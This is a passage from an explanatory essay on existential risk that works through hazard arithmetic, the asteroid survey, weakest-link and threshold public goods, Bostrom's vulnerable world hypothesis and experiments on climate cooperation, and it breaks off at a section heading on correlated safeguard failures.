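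The effect nearly disappears when the risks are small. If the two threats have risks of 0.9 and 0.1 per cent, the total risk is 0.9991 per cent. Removing the larger threat lowers the total by 0.8991 percentage points and removing the smaller lowers it by 0.0991, so the ratio is back to about nine.

Even in the bleak example, removing the smaller threat is less futile than a gain of 1 point makes it seem. It multiplies the chance of survival by 1/0.9, an improvement of 11 per cent, however large the other threat is. If someone else later removes the 90 per cent threat, the earlier work is worth 10 points instead of 1. Together the two responses gain 91 points, 9 more than the sum of their separate gains.

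### Cumulative hazard

With many threats, adding is easier than multiplying. Logarithms make this possible. Define the hazard of a threat as h = −ln(1 − r), so that the chance of surviving it is e^(−h). In this formula e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, and has nothing to do with the third factor in c × g × e. Multiplying powers of the same number means adding their exponents, so

survival = e^(−h₁) × e^(−h₂) × … = e^(−H)

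where H, the cumulative hazard, is the sum of all the separate hazards over the period.

A 1 per cent risk has a hazard of 0.01005, almost equal to the risk itself. A 10 per cent risk has a hazard of 0.105, and a 90 per cent risk has a hazard of 2.303. Adding these last two gives the two-threat world an H of 2.408, and e^(−2.408) gives the same 9 per cent chance of survival as before. The larger threat accounts for 96 per cent of the total hazard.

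H can exceed 1 because it adds up risk over time. If each decade of a century carries a 10 per cent risk, the chance of surviving the century is 0.9^10, or 34.9 per cent. If each year carries a 1 per cent risk, the chance is 36.6 per cent. As the periods get shorter and the risk in each shrinks in proportion, the chance approaches e^(−1), or 36.8 per cent, which is the chance of survival when H is 1.

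If one or more responses halve the whole cumulative hazard H, the probability of survival rises from e^(−H) to e^(−H/2), the square root of its original value.

| H before | Survival before | Survival after halving H | Gain in percentage points | Survival multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 1.005 |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 95.1% | 4.6 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 60.7% | 23.9 | 1.6 |
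| 1.39 | 25% | 50% | 25 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 0.7 | 148 |

Halving the hazard helps little if the world is already fairly safe, because there is little left to gain, or if it is very dangerous, because the remaining hazard is still enough to kill almost everyone. If x is the square root of the starting chance of survival, halving the hazard raises that chance from x² to x, a gain of x − x². The gain is largest when x is one half, where the chance of survival rises by 25 percentage points, from 25 to 50 per cent.

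The last column of the table shows that the same effect can seem large or small depending on how it is reported. When H is 10, halving it makes survival 148 times as likely but lowers the risk of extinction only from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent. When H is 0.1, halving it makes survival only 5 per cent more likely but cuts the risk of extinction almost in half, from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. Reporting the change in percentage points avoids both exaggerations, although the value of a point also depends on the risks of later centuries.

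Most partial responses remove much less than half of the total hazard. If a response removes a fraction f of it, the probability of survival rises from S to S^(1−f), and the gain is again limited. Removing a tenth of the hazard adds at most 3.9 percentage points, which happens when survival starts at about 35 per cent. Removing a hundredth adds at most about 0.4 points. These limits hold however dangerous the world is, so they are useful for quickly checking ambitious claims.

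The fraction f is the share of the hazard that the response acts on, multiplied by the response's strength. A response that halves the hazard from threats making up 40 per cent of the total removes 20 per cent of the total. The share must be based on hazard rather than the number of threats, because a response could cover nine threats out of ten and still miss the one that makes up most of the hazard.

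For the threat with the 1 per cent risk, halving c, g or e removes about 0.005 from the hazard. If H for all threats together is 0.2, this reduction is a fortieth of the total, and it raises humanity's overall chance of survival by 0.4 percentage points, from 81.9 to 82.3 per cent.

### How people divide money between risks

Few people find this arithmetic natural. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out the best way to divide a budget among independent threats and tested how close ordinary people came to it.

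In the model, each threat has a survival probability, s, if nobody spends anything on it, and an "addressability", a, which is how much that probability would rise if the whole budget went to it. Half the budget buys half the rise. A dollar improves overall survival in proportion to a/s, so the best target is the threat with the lowest ratio of s to a. Spending on that threat raises its survival probability and therefore its ratio. Once the ratio equals the next-lowest, the best plan splits the remaining money between the two threats so that their ratios stay equal.

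An invented example shows how this works.

| Threat | Survival with no spending | Survival with the whole budget | Ratio s/a | Best share of the budget | Survival after spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 80% | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 90% | 8 | 0% | 80% |

The best plan raises the chance of surviving all three threats from 6.4 to 20 per cent. An even split raises it only to 14.8 per cent. A and B respond equally well to money, but the plan gives A three times as much because humanity is less likely to survive A.

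Elga and his co-authors give a more striking example, in which the probabilities of surviving two risks are 4 and 40 per cent. Raising the 4 to 9 per cent makes overall survival 3.6 per cent, while raising the 40 to 80 per cent makes it only 3.2 per cent. The five-point improvement therefore increases overall survival more than the forty-point one.

For the first experiment, in November 2023, the team recruited Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of the 1,199 who signed up, 783 completed the task and passed an attention check. Each played the director of an organisation working to reduce existential risk and divided a hypothetical $100 million among three disasters to minimise the chance that any of them would happen. The researchers wrote 120 such problems, and each participant did six.

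Participants spread the money too evenly. Their answers averaged 1.03 on entropy, a measure of how evenly someone divides a sum, while the best answers averaged 0.83. Participants generally gave more to the threats that responded better to spending, as they should have, but too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. The team fitted a simple rule of thumb to the answers to measure the weight people gave each consideration. To match the best answers, participants would have had to raise the weight on addressability (how well a threat responds to spending) from 2.39 to 2.98, and the weight on survival probability from 0.97 to 3.63.

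People may have had trouble with the wording or the arithmetic, so in January 2024 the researchers gave the same problems to two new groups. One group of 797 saw how much the money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which it would multiply that chance, which left them little to calculate. Neither group did better than the original group. The multiplying factor seems to have confused people, since 59 per cent of those who saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third of those who saw the other versions.

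The study had 2,072 participants and the result was similar under all three wordings, so the bias is probably real for problems of this kind. The team tested only members of the public, so it is unknown whether officials share the bias. The researchers also assume in their model that the last dollar does as much good as the first, which they call unrealistic. If returns diminish, it makes sense to spread the money to some extent. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers several complete spending plans, each labelled with its estimated reduction in the total risk, instead of asking them to compare measures one by one.

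The problems were also much bleaker than most views of the real world. In the paper's illustrative example, the three disasters have probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 per cent, so humanity has less than a 0.08 per cent chance of avoiding all of them. Vasco Grilo raised this point under Elga's post about the study on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks the chance of surviving the near future is close to 100 per cent, in which case the reductions in separate risks can be added together.

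Grilo supported this with a short derivation. Suppose two threats have risks r₁ and r₂, and a response reduces them by small amounts d₁ and d₂. The chance of survival rises by

(1 − r₂) × d₁ + (1 − r₁) × d₂ + d₁ × d₂

If neither risk is above 10 per cent, both brackets lie between 0.9 and 1 and the last term is tiny, so the gain is roughly d₁ + d₂. Someone with a modest sum to spend can then choose whatever buys the largest reduction per dollar and ignore how big each risk was initially.

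Elga largely agreed, and calculated how much the shortcut misses. If the survival probabilities are 90 and 99 per cent, a small improvement to the first does 10 per cent more good than the same improvement to the second. At 80 and 99 per cent, it does about 24 per cent more good.

A correction of 10 per cent hardly matters when estimates for a single threat, such as engineered pandemics, differ so widely. Grilo's shortcut is therefore good enough for comparing two responses, unless one believes that a single threat is very large. It is less reliable for calculating how much a response achieves. With ten independent threats of 10 per cent each, removing one adds 3.9 percentage points to the chance of survival, but the shortcut gives 10. The ranking of responses does not change, because the other nine threats reduce the value of every response equally.

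The objection does not fully excuse the participants either. If the risks are small and returns do not diminish, the best plan is to spend the whole budget on the threat where money is most effective, so splitting it evenly would also be a mistake in that case.

### The asteroid survey

The search for near-Earth asteroids is a partial response with unusually good records. It covers one threat, and mainly the larger objects. In 1991 a working group sponsored by NASA designed the Spaceguard Survey, and in 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across within ten years. An object that size could kill billions of people if it hit Earth.

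The planetary scientist Alan Harris assessed the survey's results for NASA and summarised them in *Nature* in June 2008. *NEO News (07/01/08) Population and impact frequency* (Morrison, 2008) reprinted the article with comments. Astronomers had found 742 of the 940 large asteroids that Harris estimated to exist, so the survey was 79 per cent complete and had narrowly missed its target.

The objects already found made up 79 per cent of the total number, but finding them reduced the risk by more than that. Harris calculated that they accounted for more than 90 per cent of the impact risk and that the danger of any of them hitting the Earth in the next 50 to 100 years was negligible.

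Before the survey, scientists thought an average person was about as likely to die in an impact as in a commercial plane crash. Afterwards, Harris compared the risk from the undiscovered objects with the risk of dying in a fireworks accident. He also lowered the estimate of expected deaths from the smaller asteroids that a new survey would look for, from 300 a year to about 80, but only because there turned out to be fewer of them than people had assumed, so this drop doesn't measure how far the survey lowered the risk.

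#### Did the danger itself fall?

According to a status report on SpaceRef, the asteroid survey reduces the risk of being hit by an *unknown* asteroid. The report was responding to people who objected that the survey had changed only the accuracy of what scientists knew, not the actual risk, because observing an asteroid does not move it. Once astronomers know an orbit well, the object either will or will not hit the Earth in the next century, so there is no point in talking about the probability of an impact.

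Finding an asteroid prevents an impact only if it is on course to hit and someone then deflects it. In 2022 NASA showed that deflection is possible by crashing its DART spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changing its path. But according to The Washington Times (2026), space officials say that humanity currently has no means of deflecting an asteroid. So far the survey has mostly provided reassurance about large asteroids and has not prevented an impact. That reassurance is still enough to help decide where to spend money next, because it shows that less of the danger remains.

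#### The latest counts

Cooper (2011), in *Asteroid census reduces risk to Earth*, reported an estimate, based on an infrared survey from space, that 93 per cent of large asteroids had been found. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 large asteroids and estimates that about 50 remain to be found, which makes the search 95 per cent complete. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) counts more than 42,000 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes and reports that over 95 per cent of the large ones have been found.

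A more cautious estimate, from *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024), is that there are 964 large objects and that surveys had found about 88 per cent of them. Even the number of kilometre-sized asteroids is uncertain, because astronomers measure how bright an object looks and have to infer its size from how reflective it probably is. If surveys have found 88 per cent, more than twice as many remain undiscovered as if they have found 95 per cent.

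| Size of asteroid | Share found | Average time between impacts | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 km | Probably all | 100 million years | Comparable to the impact that killed the dinosaurs |
| Over 1 km | About 88 to 95% | 100,000 to 1 million years | Global; billions could die |
| 140 m to 1 km | About 40 to 45% | About 10,000 years | A region or a continent |
| About 50 m | Very few | 500 to 1,500 years | Local |

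#### What the survey leaves uncovered

Most medium-sized asteroids have not been found. NASA's count for August 2025 lists 11,373 objects over 140 metres, with about 14,000 left to find. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) estimates that only 26 to 34 per cent of all those over about 100 metres have been found. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) simulates the ten-year survey by the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and predicts that it will find 73 per cent of the asteroids over 140 metres whose orbits pass close to the Earth's.

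These objects matter a good deal for public safety but much less for extinction, because the damage from an impact would be regional. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) estimates that an object at least 140 metres across hits Earth about every 11,000 years, and it could destroy a large city. Harris pointed out that the cost of reducing the risk further rises steeply as the objects get smaller, and he thought the remaining danger was already negligible next to other risks in life. Morrison noted that some of his colleagues found that danger unacceptable.

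*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* argues that the undiscovered asteroids probably have orbits much like those of the known ones, so estimates of the remaining risk are unlikely to be wildly wrong. The paper makes an exception for objects from outside the solar system.

Comets are another gap, although Chapman (2004) expected them to contribute only about 1 per cent of the total impact risk. If a survey eliminates nine-tenths of the total risk but none of the risk from comets, comets make up about a tenth of what remains. They also account for a larger share of the largest impacts. Astronomers have probably found all the ten-kilometre asteroids, so a large comet may now be the most likely kind of impact to threaten the whole species within the next century.

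#### The effect on the total risk

Harris measured risk in expected deaths, so his figure of 90 per cent does not translate directly into a lower chance of extinction, but we can still make a rough estimate. An asteroid about ten kilometres across hits once in 100 million years on average, or one chance in a million per century. That is also the chance of extinction from such an impact if we assume, pessimistically, that it would kill everyone. Kilometre-sized asteroids hit at most about once in 100,000 years, or one chance in 1,000 per century. If as many as one in a hundred of those impacts caused extinction, which is a guess and probably a high one, they would add one chance in 100,000 per century.

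The survey found nearly all of these objects and showed that none is heading for Earth, which removed a hazard of roughly 0.00001 for the century. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, which corresponds to a total hazard (H) of 0.18. His figure is a personal judgement, and it includes catastrophes that people would survive. If his figure is right, the survey removed about one part in 18,000 of the total hazard, although it eliminated over nine-tenths of the threat from these objects.

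Ord also estimates that wars between great powers contribute more than one percentage point of existential risk, more than all natural threats combined, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Reducing that risk by a thousandth would lower the total risk about as much as the whole asteroid survey has.

If Ord is far too pessimistic, the survey removed a larger share of the total risk. If that risk were one in 6,000, for example, the survey would have removed about 6 per cent of it. The gain in the chance of surviving the century would hardly change, at roughly one in 100,000 in both cases.

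## Recognising threats that partial coverage barely affects

The asteroid survey found about nine-tenths of the large asteroids and dealt with about nine-tenths of the risk from them. But guarding nine of the ten laboratories that hold a deadly virus may do almost nothing to stop a terrorist who can go to the tenth. The effect of partial coverage depends on how separate efforts combine. Economists have studied this question because it also affects how countries share the cost of protecting one another.

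### Four ways that protection adds up

Economists usually assume that contributions to a common good simply add together. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) compares that rule with two others. Everyone gets the protection that the smallest contributor provides under the weakest-link rule, and the protection that the largest contributor provides under the best-shot rule. *Why cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) uses the same three categories for goods that benefit every country, such as the eradication of a disease. A fourth possibility is a threshold, below which contributions achieve nothing.

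Suppose each of ten equal countries either does its full share or does nothing. The table gives the resulting protection as a percentage of the maximum.

| How protection adds up | One country acts | Five act | Nine act | All ten act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every contribution counts | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| The weakest link decides | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The best single effort decides | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
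| Nothing helps until eight countries act | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

**Every contribution counts.** Extreme climate change roughly fits this description, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever it comes from. Small countries can stay out without ruining the effort. Anomaly (2009) points out in a review of *Why Cooperate?* that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter much.

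The difficulty is getting enough large emitters to take part. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) present a model by Barrett in which a country pays 1 to cut its emissions and every country, including itself, gains b. If b is 0.3, no country gains by acting alone, but four countries acting together each gain 1.2 for a cost of 1. A treaty with four members is stable because it would collapse if one of them left. Among ten countries, it achieves 40 per cent of what full cooperation would. If b is 0.6, two members are enough to make a treaty worthwhile, so only two join, and they achieve 20 per cent. In this model, partial coverage always does some good, but it falls further short of full cooperation when the benefit from each country's cuts is larger.

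Treaties can change these incentives. Anomaly reports Barrett's comparison of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Once enough countries had signed, Montreal imposed trade sanctions on those that refused to comply, and most countries joined. Kyoto set limits for only the 38 wealthiest countries, so more than 150 others could benefit without contributing. Anomaly adds that replacing the chemicals that damage ozone was also much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels.

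Partial coverage does little when protection depends on the weakest link. Anomaly's example is polio, which can return from any country that has not eliminated it. An engineered virus that could spread worldwide from one unguarded laboratory would pose the same problem on an existential scale. Advanced AI would be similar if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe. One careful developer's restraint might then achieve little by itself.

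Whether a set of laboratories is a weakest-link problem depends on the threat. If each of ten laboratories has a 1 per cent chance of accidentally releasing the virus in a century, the total risk is 9.6 per cent. Making nine of them perfectly safe lowers it to 1 per cent, and each laboratory made safe contributes to that reduction. But protecting the same nine may achieve almost nothing against a determined thief who can choose to steal the virus from the tenth.

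**For some threats, the outcome depends on the best single effort.** If one country deflects an asteroid, it saves every other country too. Similarly, one refuge that survives with enough people could continue the species. Coverage can therefore be very low, but at least one effort has to be strong enough on its own, because several unfinished spacecraft can't do the work of a finished one.

The danger is that everyone waits for someone else to contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer's theory predicts that people will leave the work to others most often under the best-shot rule and least often under the weakest-link rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. People who want to be safe have good reason to contribute when their own failure would ruin everything. This is mildly encouraging for weakest-link threats, but a terrorist does not want to be safe, and a failed state may want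 to help but be unable to.

**Coverage below a threshold doesn't help.** The Bochum slides give the example of smallpox, which persists below a critical level of vaccination and dies out above it. If each case would infect R people in a population without immunity, vaccinating a share v of the population lowers that number to R × (1 − v). The outbreak shrinks once this number is below 1, which requires v to be greater than 1 − 1/R. For a disease with an R of 5, the threshold is 80 per cent. An existential example would be a level of warming beyond which the climate moved irreversibly to a state that could not support humanity.

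Few real thresholds are as strict as the one in the table. Vaccinating 60 per cent of people would not eliminate the disease, but it would protect most of those vaccinated. Many weakest-link problems are not strict either. Economists call a problem "weaker-link" if the smallest contributions matter most but the others still count.

### Bostrom's case against partial measures

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the strongest argument that some threats require near-complete coverage. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (mixed or moderately harmful technologies). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

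According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

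His main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No single person could then destroy civilisation, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city. He contrasts this with two harder technologies, each of which takes a team of five semi-skilled people a year to use. Most cities might escape if the team produces one small nuclear device, but if it produces a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years because only one team needs to succeed.

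His argument against reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction can be set out in four steps:

1. With some technologies, one willing person anywhere would be enough to devastate civilisation.
2. In a population of billions, some people will be willing. Bostrom finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people today.
3. It may be completely infeasible to reduce their number to zero.
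4. So reducing their number would do nothing to prevent devastation by those technologies.

He applies similar reasoning to states. If one malicious use of a biological technology could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one country to lack the means to prevent it. His general remedy combines strong global governance with extremely effective policing, which would probably need constant surveillance of everyone. He acknowledges that both could help a despotic regime, and leaves open whether they would be desirable overall.

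### Why halving the number might remove only 5 to 10 per cent of the risk

Not every dangerous technology would let one person devastate civilisation, so Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might still reduce the risk from technologies of this kind by 5 or 10 per cent. He gives his reasoning in words, but it can be turned into a short calculation.

Let n be the number of people willing and able to use the technology destructively, and m the number who would have to do so to devastate civilisation. Devastation follows if n is at least m. Since Bostrom is considering technologies that would make devastation extremely likely, m must lie between 1 and n.

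Nobody knows where m lies, so he spreads the probability evenly over powers of ten. m is then as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. If the range covers k powers of ten, each has a probability of 1/k.

Halving n prevents devastation only if m lies between n/2 and n. That interval covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, of a power of ten. So

share of the risk removed = log₁₀ 2 / k ≈ 0.30/k

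With 1,000 willing people, k is 3 and halving their number removes 10 per cent of the risk. With a million, k is 6 and halving removes 5 per cent. For the 8,000 people in the argument above, halving removes 7.7 per cent.

Replacing the 2 in the formula with a larger number gives the effect of a deeper cut.

| Cut in the number of willing people | Risk removed if there are 1,000 | Risk removed if there are 1,000,000 |
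|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 33% | 17% |
| 99% | 67% | 33% |

Going from a 90 to a 99 per cent cut removes as much risk as going from nothing to 90 per cent, whereas the first improvements usually do the most good. A programme that looks disappointing at a 50 per cent cut could therefore be worthwhile if it can go much further. But even reducing the number of people from 1,000 to one would leave the risk from technologies that a single person could use to devastate civilisation.

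The calculation assumes that every willing person succeeds, that all of them are equally dangerous and that removing some of them has no indirect effects. It depends most on the even spread over powers of ten. If every whole number from 1 to 1,000 were equally likely instead, m would be above 500 half the time, and halving the number of willing people would remove 50 per cent of the risk.

Bostrom's choice is the more natural of the two, because weapons differ so much in how many people they can kill. Killing 15 per cent of humanity, or 1.2 billion people, would take 1,200 attackers who each killed a million, but only two who each killed a billion. He thinks it about equally likely that such a technology would let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. That is a guess about technologies nobody has invented. The calculation supports any particular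 percentage less well than it supports the general conclusion that halving the number of attackers need not halve the risk.

### Devastation is not extinction

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Even if 15 per cent of people died, about 6.8 billion would be left. His calculation therefore does not apply directly to extinction.

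If each attacker could destroy one city, a few hundred or a few thousand of them might devastate civilisation, but people in remote places would survive the attacks. Whether humanity then went extinct would depend on what followed. With a pathogen that kept spreading by itself, one attacker might be enough to cause either a global catastrophe or extinction. For technologies like that, halving the number of attackers could reduce the risk of extinction by less than 5 per cent.

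However, the estimate covers only prevention. Even if a release is almost certain, halving the chance that the outbreak becomes global, or that nobody survives it, still halves the risk of extinction from that threat. Bostrom's argument is therefore a reason to doubt partial prevention, and possibly to spend more on measures that limit the spread or help some people survive.

### Bostrom's own exceptions

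Bostrom accepts that partial measures can work while a dangerous technology is still hard to use. For the first few years, using it might require special equipment and training that only biologists in certain laboratories have. Screening applicants to those laboratories could then make a real difference.

His figure of one willing person in a million helps to explain why. Among 100,000 specialists, the expected number of willing people is 0.1, so there is about a 10 per cent chance of at least one. Screening that catches half of them lowers that chance to about 5 per cent. Once anyone can use the technology, catching half of the 8,000 willing people still leaves 4,000, which doesn't help if one is enough. Halving the cumulative hazard therefore nearly halves the risk when the hazard is small, but barely changes it when the hazard is huge.

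A weakest link makes partial measures futile only when many attacks would otherwise succeed. If only one successful attack is likely in a thousand years, a measure that prevents half of such attacks is well worth taking.

Bostrom also thinks changing motives is more promising when only a few powerful states have the dangerous technology. If striking first with nuclear weapons offered a large advantage, making even a few of the states involved more peaceful would help a great deal. Persuading them would be hard, but not as hard as persuading almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

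Greenhouse gases are another exception. Dangerous emissions take a long time to build up and governments can punish polluters afterwards, so the effort can succeed even if a few escape. But Bostrom also imagines an action that would save each person who took it a small part of their yearly income, and would devastate civilisation if half the world took it. Suppose that most people would resist a gain of up to 1 per cent of their income. A campaign that doubled this to 2 per cent would prevent disaster only if the action happened to save people between 1 and 2 per cent. No single person matters in this case, but a large change in attitudes could still easily fall short of the threshold for preventing disaster.

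Bostrom suggests that people might begin with partial solutions, such as tracking biological materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy the machines that make it. He warns that these measures cover only some of the possible dangers and may not work for long.

### Replies to Bostrom

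In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, because repressive governments and totalitarian ideologies create many of the people in it. Reducing repression could therefore keep the group from growing, while the surveillance that Bostrom discusses might enlarge it by radicalising more people. Ćirković recommends helping potential attackers to give up their beliefs, which he says would buy time even if some attackers remained.

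This is a reasonable worry about surveillance, but Ćirković offers little evidence of how large the effect would be. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards kill her father during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth.

Ćirković also thinks that using even a very dangerous technology would probably take a minimum number of people working together, which would make partial measures more useful. If at least ten of 1,000 willing people had to act, m would range over two powers of ten instead of three, and halving the group would remove 15 per cent of the risk instead of 10. Attackers who had to find and trust one another would also be easier to catch than someone working alone.

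Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis seriously but questions whether a technology is dangerous in itself. How much harm it can do also depends on what else exists. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building codes. A pathogen's effect likewise depends on how well people's immune systems respond to it.

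This matters for partial measures because a defence can raise the number of attackers needed, even if it doesn't reduce the number who are willing. In Bostrom's model, doubling m has the same effect as halving n. If vaccines and cleaner indoor air meant that devastation took 100 times as many attacks, whatever the pathogen, they would remove two-thirds of the risk in the case with 1,000 attackers. A defence that works against many pathogens may therefore reduce risk far more than a campaign to change people's minds, although nobody knows whether a hundredfold improvement is possible.

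Nielsen is extremely wary of surveillance on the scale Bostrom describes, and suspects there are other solutions. He still asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as today's. Most existing systems have little outside oversight, so he sees plenty of room for improvement. He does not yet have a design, and the idea does not solve the weakest-link problem, since countries that refused to join could still shelter an attacker.

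### Experiments with thresholds

Threshold problems raise a different difficulty, because everyone may want to reach the target, but each would prefer that the others pay for it. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested how people act in this position.

Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group had paid in at least €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, everyone risked losing all of it. A player's fair share was €2 a round, or €20 in total.

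The researchers set the chance of that loss at 90, 50 or 10 per cent. A player in a successful group who paid the fair share kept €20. If nobody paid anything, each player would keep an average of €4 when the chance of loss was 90 per cent, €20 when it was 50 per cent, and €36 when it was 10 per cent. Reaching the target was therefore clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk.

Even then, only half of the groups reached it, and the others fell just short. At the two lower risks, the groups generally failed. The near misses show most clearly how little partial effort can achieve below a threshold. A group that paid in €118 had paid almost enough to be safe, but it faced the same risk as one that paid nothing.

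The students knew exactly where the threshold was, which is rarely true of real threats. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players are unsure how bad the disaster would be or where the threshold lies. Cooperation to avoid the disaster was virtually assured when players knew the threshold, even if they did not know how much they stood to lose, but it collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

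An adapted version of Milinski's game shows why. Suppose the six players have paid in €118 between them, and each has €20 left and will lose it if the group misses the target. If the target is known to be €120, a player who pays another €2 saves their remaining €18. If the target could be anywhere between €90 and €150, another €2 lowers the chance of missing it by only about 3 percentage points. That reduction is worth about 60 cents to the player who pays, so a selfish player keeps the money, even though the reduction is worth more than €3 to the group.

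An uncertain threshold therefore gives each player less reason to pay, but it also means that every payment lowers the group's risk, because any €2 might be the one that reaches the target. Likewise, a partial step against a real threat with an unknown threshold is not worthless merely because it might fall short.

Later versions of Milinski's game changed other conditions. When another team ran it with 240 students, groups did better if players could announce what they intended to pay, and worse if some players started out richer than others. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes an experiment in which groups that gave more than half of their money earned a bonus of €45 per player. Some groups would receive the bonus soon afterwards. For others, the researchers would spend it on planting trees that would mainly benefit later generations,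 and none of these groups reached the target.

In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) made the players more like countries. Groups of 18 people split into six "countries" of three and played three games of ten rounds. In one version, each country elected a representative to decide for it. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who paid less than their share and relied on fairer players to make up most of the difference. A group can thus sometimes reach a threshold even if several members contribute too little, as long as the others are able and willing to cover the gap.

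### What a game for €40 can show about states

The success rate in Milinski's experiment depended on the size of the target, the chance of loss and the number of players, all of which the researchers chose. The result therefore cannot support a forecast that humans have a fifty-fifty chance of cooperating on climate change, which is how Popular Science (2008) presented it.

Milinski told Inter Press Service that cooperation declines as groups get larger and that real climate negotiations are much more complicated. The students also had a clear goal and simple rules, which negotiators often lack. But states, unlike the students, can sign treaties, inspect one another, impose trade sanctions and pay poorer countries to take part. Such measures helped the Montreal Protocol succeed, so states may cooperate better than the games suggest.

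Milinski argues in the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* that the games capture the basic interaction at a climate conference. That is plausible for the incentives. If people who fully understand the rules still fail to reach a known target that would benefit all of them, it would be unwise to assume that governments will reach one just because it is in their common interest. The contrast between known and unknown thresholds is also likely to hold more widely, because it follows from the arithmetic as well as from the students' behaviour. However, the percentages from the games should not be applied to states.

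### Telling which kind of problem a threat is

A useful test is to imagine a response that covers everything except one place or actor, and ask how much harm could still come from the gap. If the harm is roughly proportional to the size of the gap, every contribution helps, but if it is nearly the whole disaster, the threat is a weakest-link problem. The main warning signs are harm that spreads by itself, such as an infection, and an enemy who looks for gaps.

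The number of possible gaps also matters. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, believed anyone who had the plutonium could build a crude bomb with alarming ease. But plutonium is very hard to make, so guarding a limited number of sites provides a good deal of protection. If the dangerous ingredient were in every kitchen, guarding half of the supply would be pointless.

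The benefit of partial coverage also depends on how many successful attacks or accidents people expect, and how many would cause the disaster. If one would be enough, halving the expected number roughly halves the risk when even one is unlikely, but achieves very little when dozens are likely.

A self-reinforcing process may indicate a threshold, because there is often a point beyond which it continues without further help. Epidemics and some changes in climate work this way. It is then worth estimating how close the world is to that point and how precise that estimate is. The best-shot rule is usually the easiest to recognise, because one success protects people who did not contribute to it.

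How much partial coverage helps can vary between defence layers, so it is better to classify each task than the threat as a whole. An engineered pandemic, for example, involves several kinds of problem.

| Defence layer | Task | How efforts combine | What covering half would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Keep a virus from determined attackers | The weakest link decides | Little, if they can use an unguarded supplier |
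| Prevention | Avoid laboratory accidents | Every contribution counts | Prevent about half of them |
| Response | Invent a vaccine | The best single effort decides | Everything needed, if one team succeeds |
| Response | Vaccinate the population | Mostly a threshold | Protect many people, but perhaps not end the outbreak |
| Resilience | Keep a viable community uninfected | The best single effort decides | Enough for survival, if one such community holds out |

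Someone who could afford to guard only half the suppliers might therefore do more to prevent extinction by paying for a vaccine team or a refuge. The case for guarding suppliers is stronger if there are few of them, or if the other half will soon be guarded too.

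## Checking for shared failures and cancelling reactions

If three safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, and fail independently, all three will fail together only 0.1 per cent of the time. But one event can often disable several safeguards, so the real chance may be much higher. People may also react to a safeguard in ways that undo part of its benefit. Either effect can make a response worth much less than it seems.

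### When safeguards fail together

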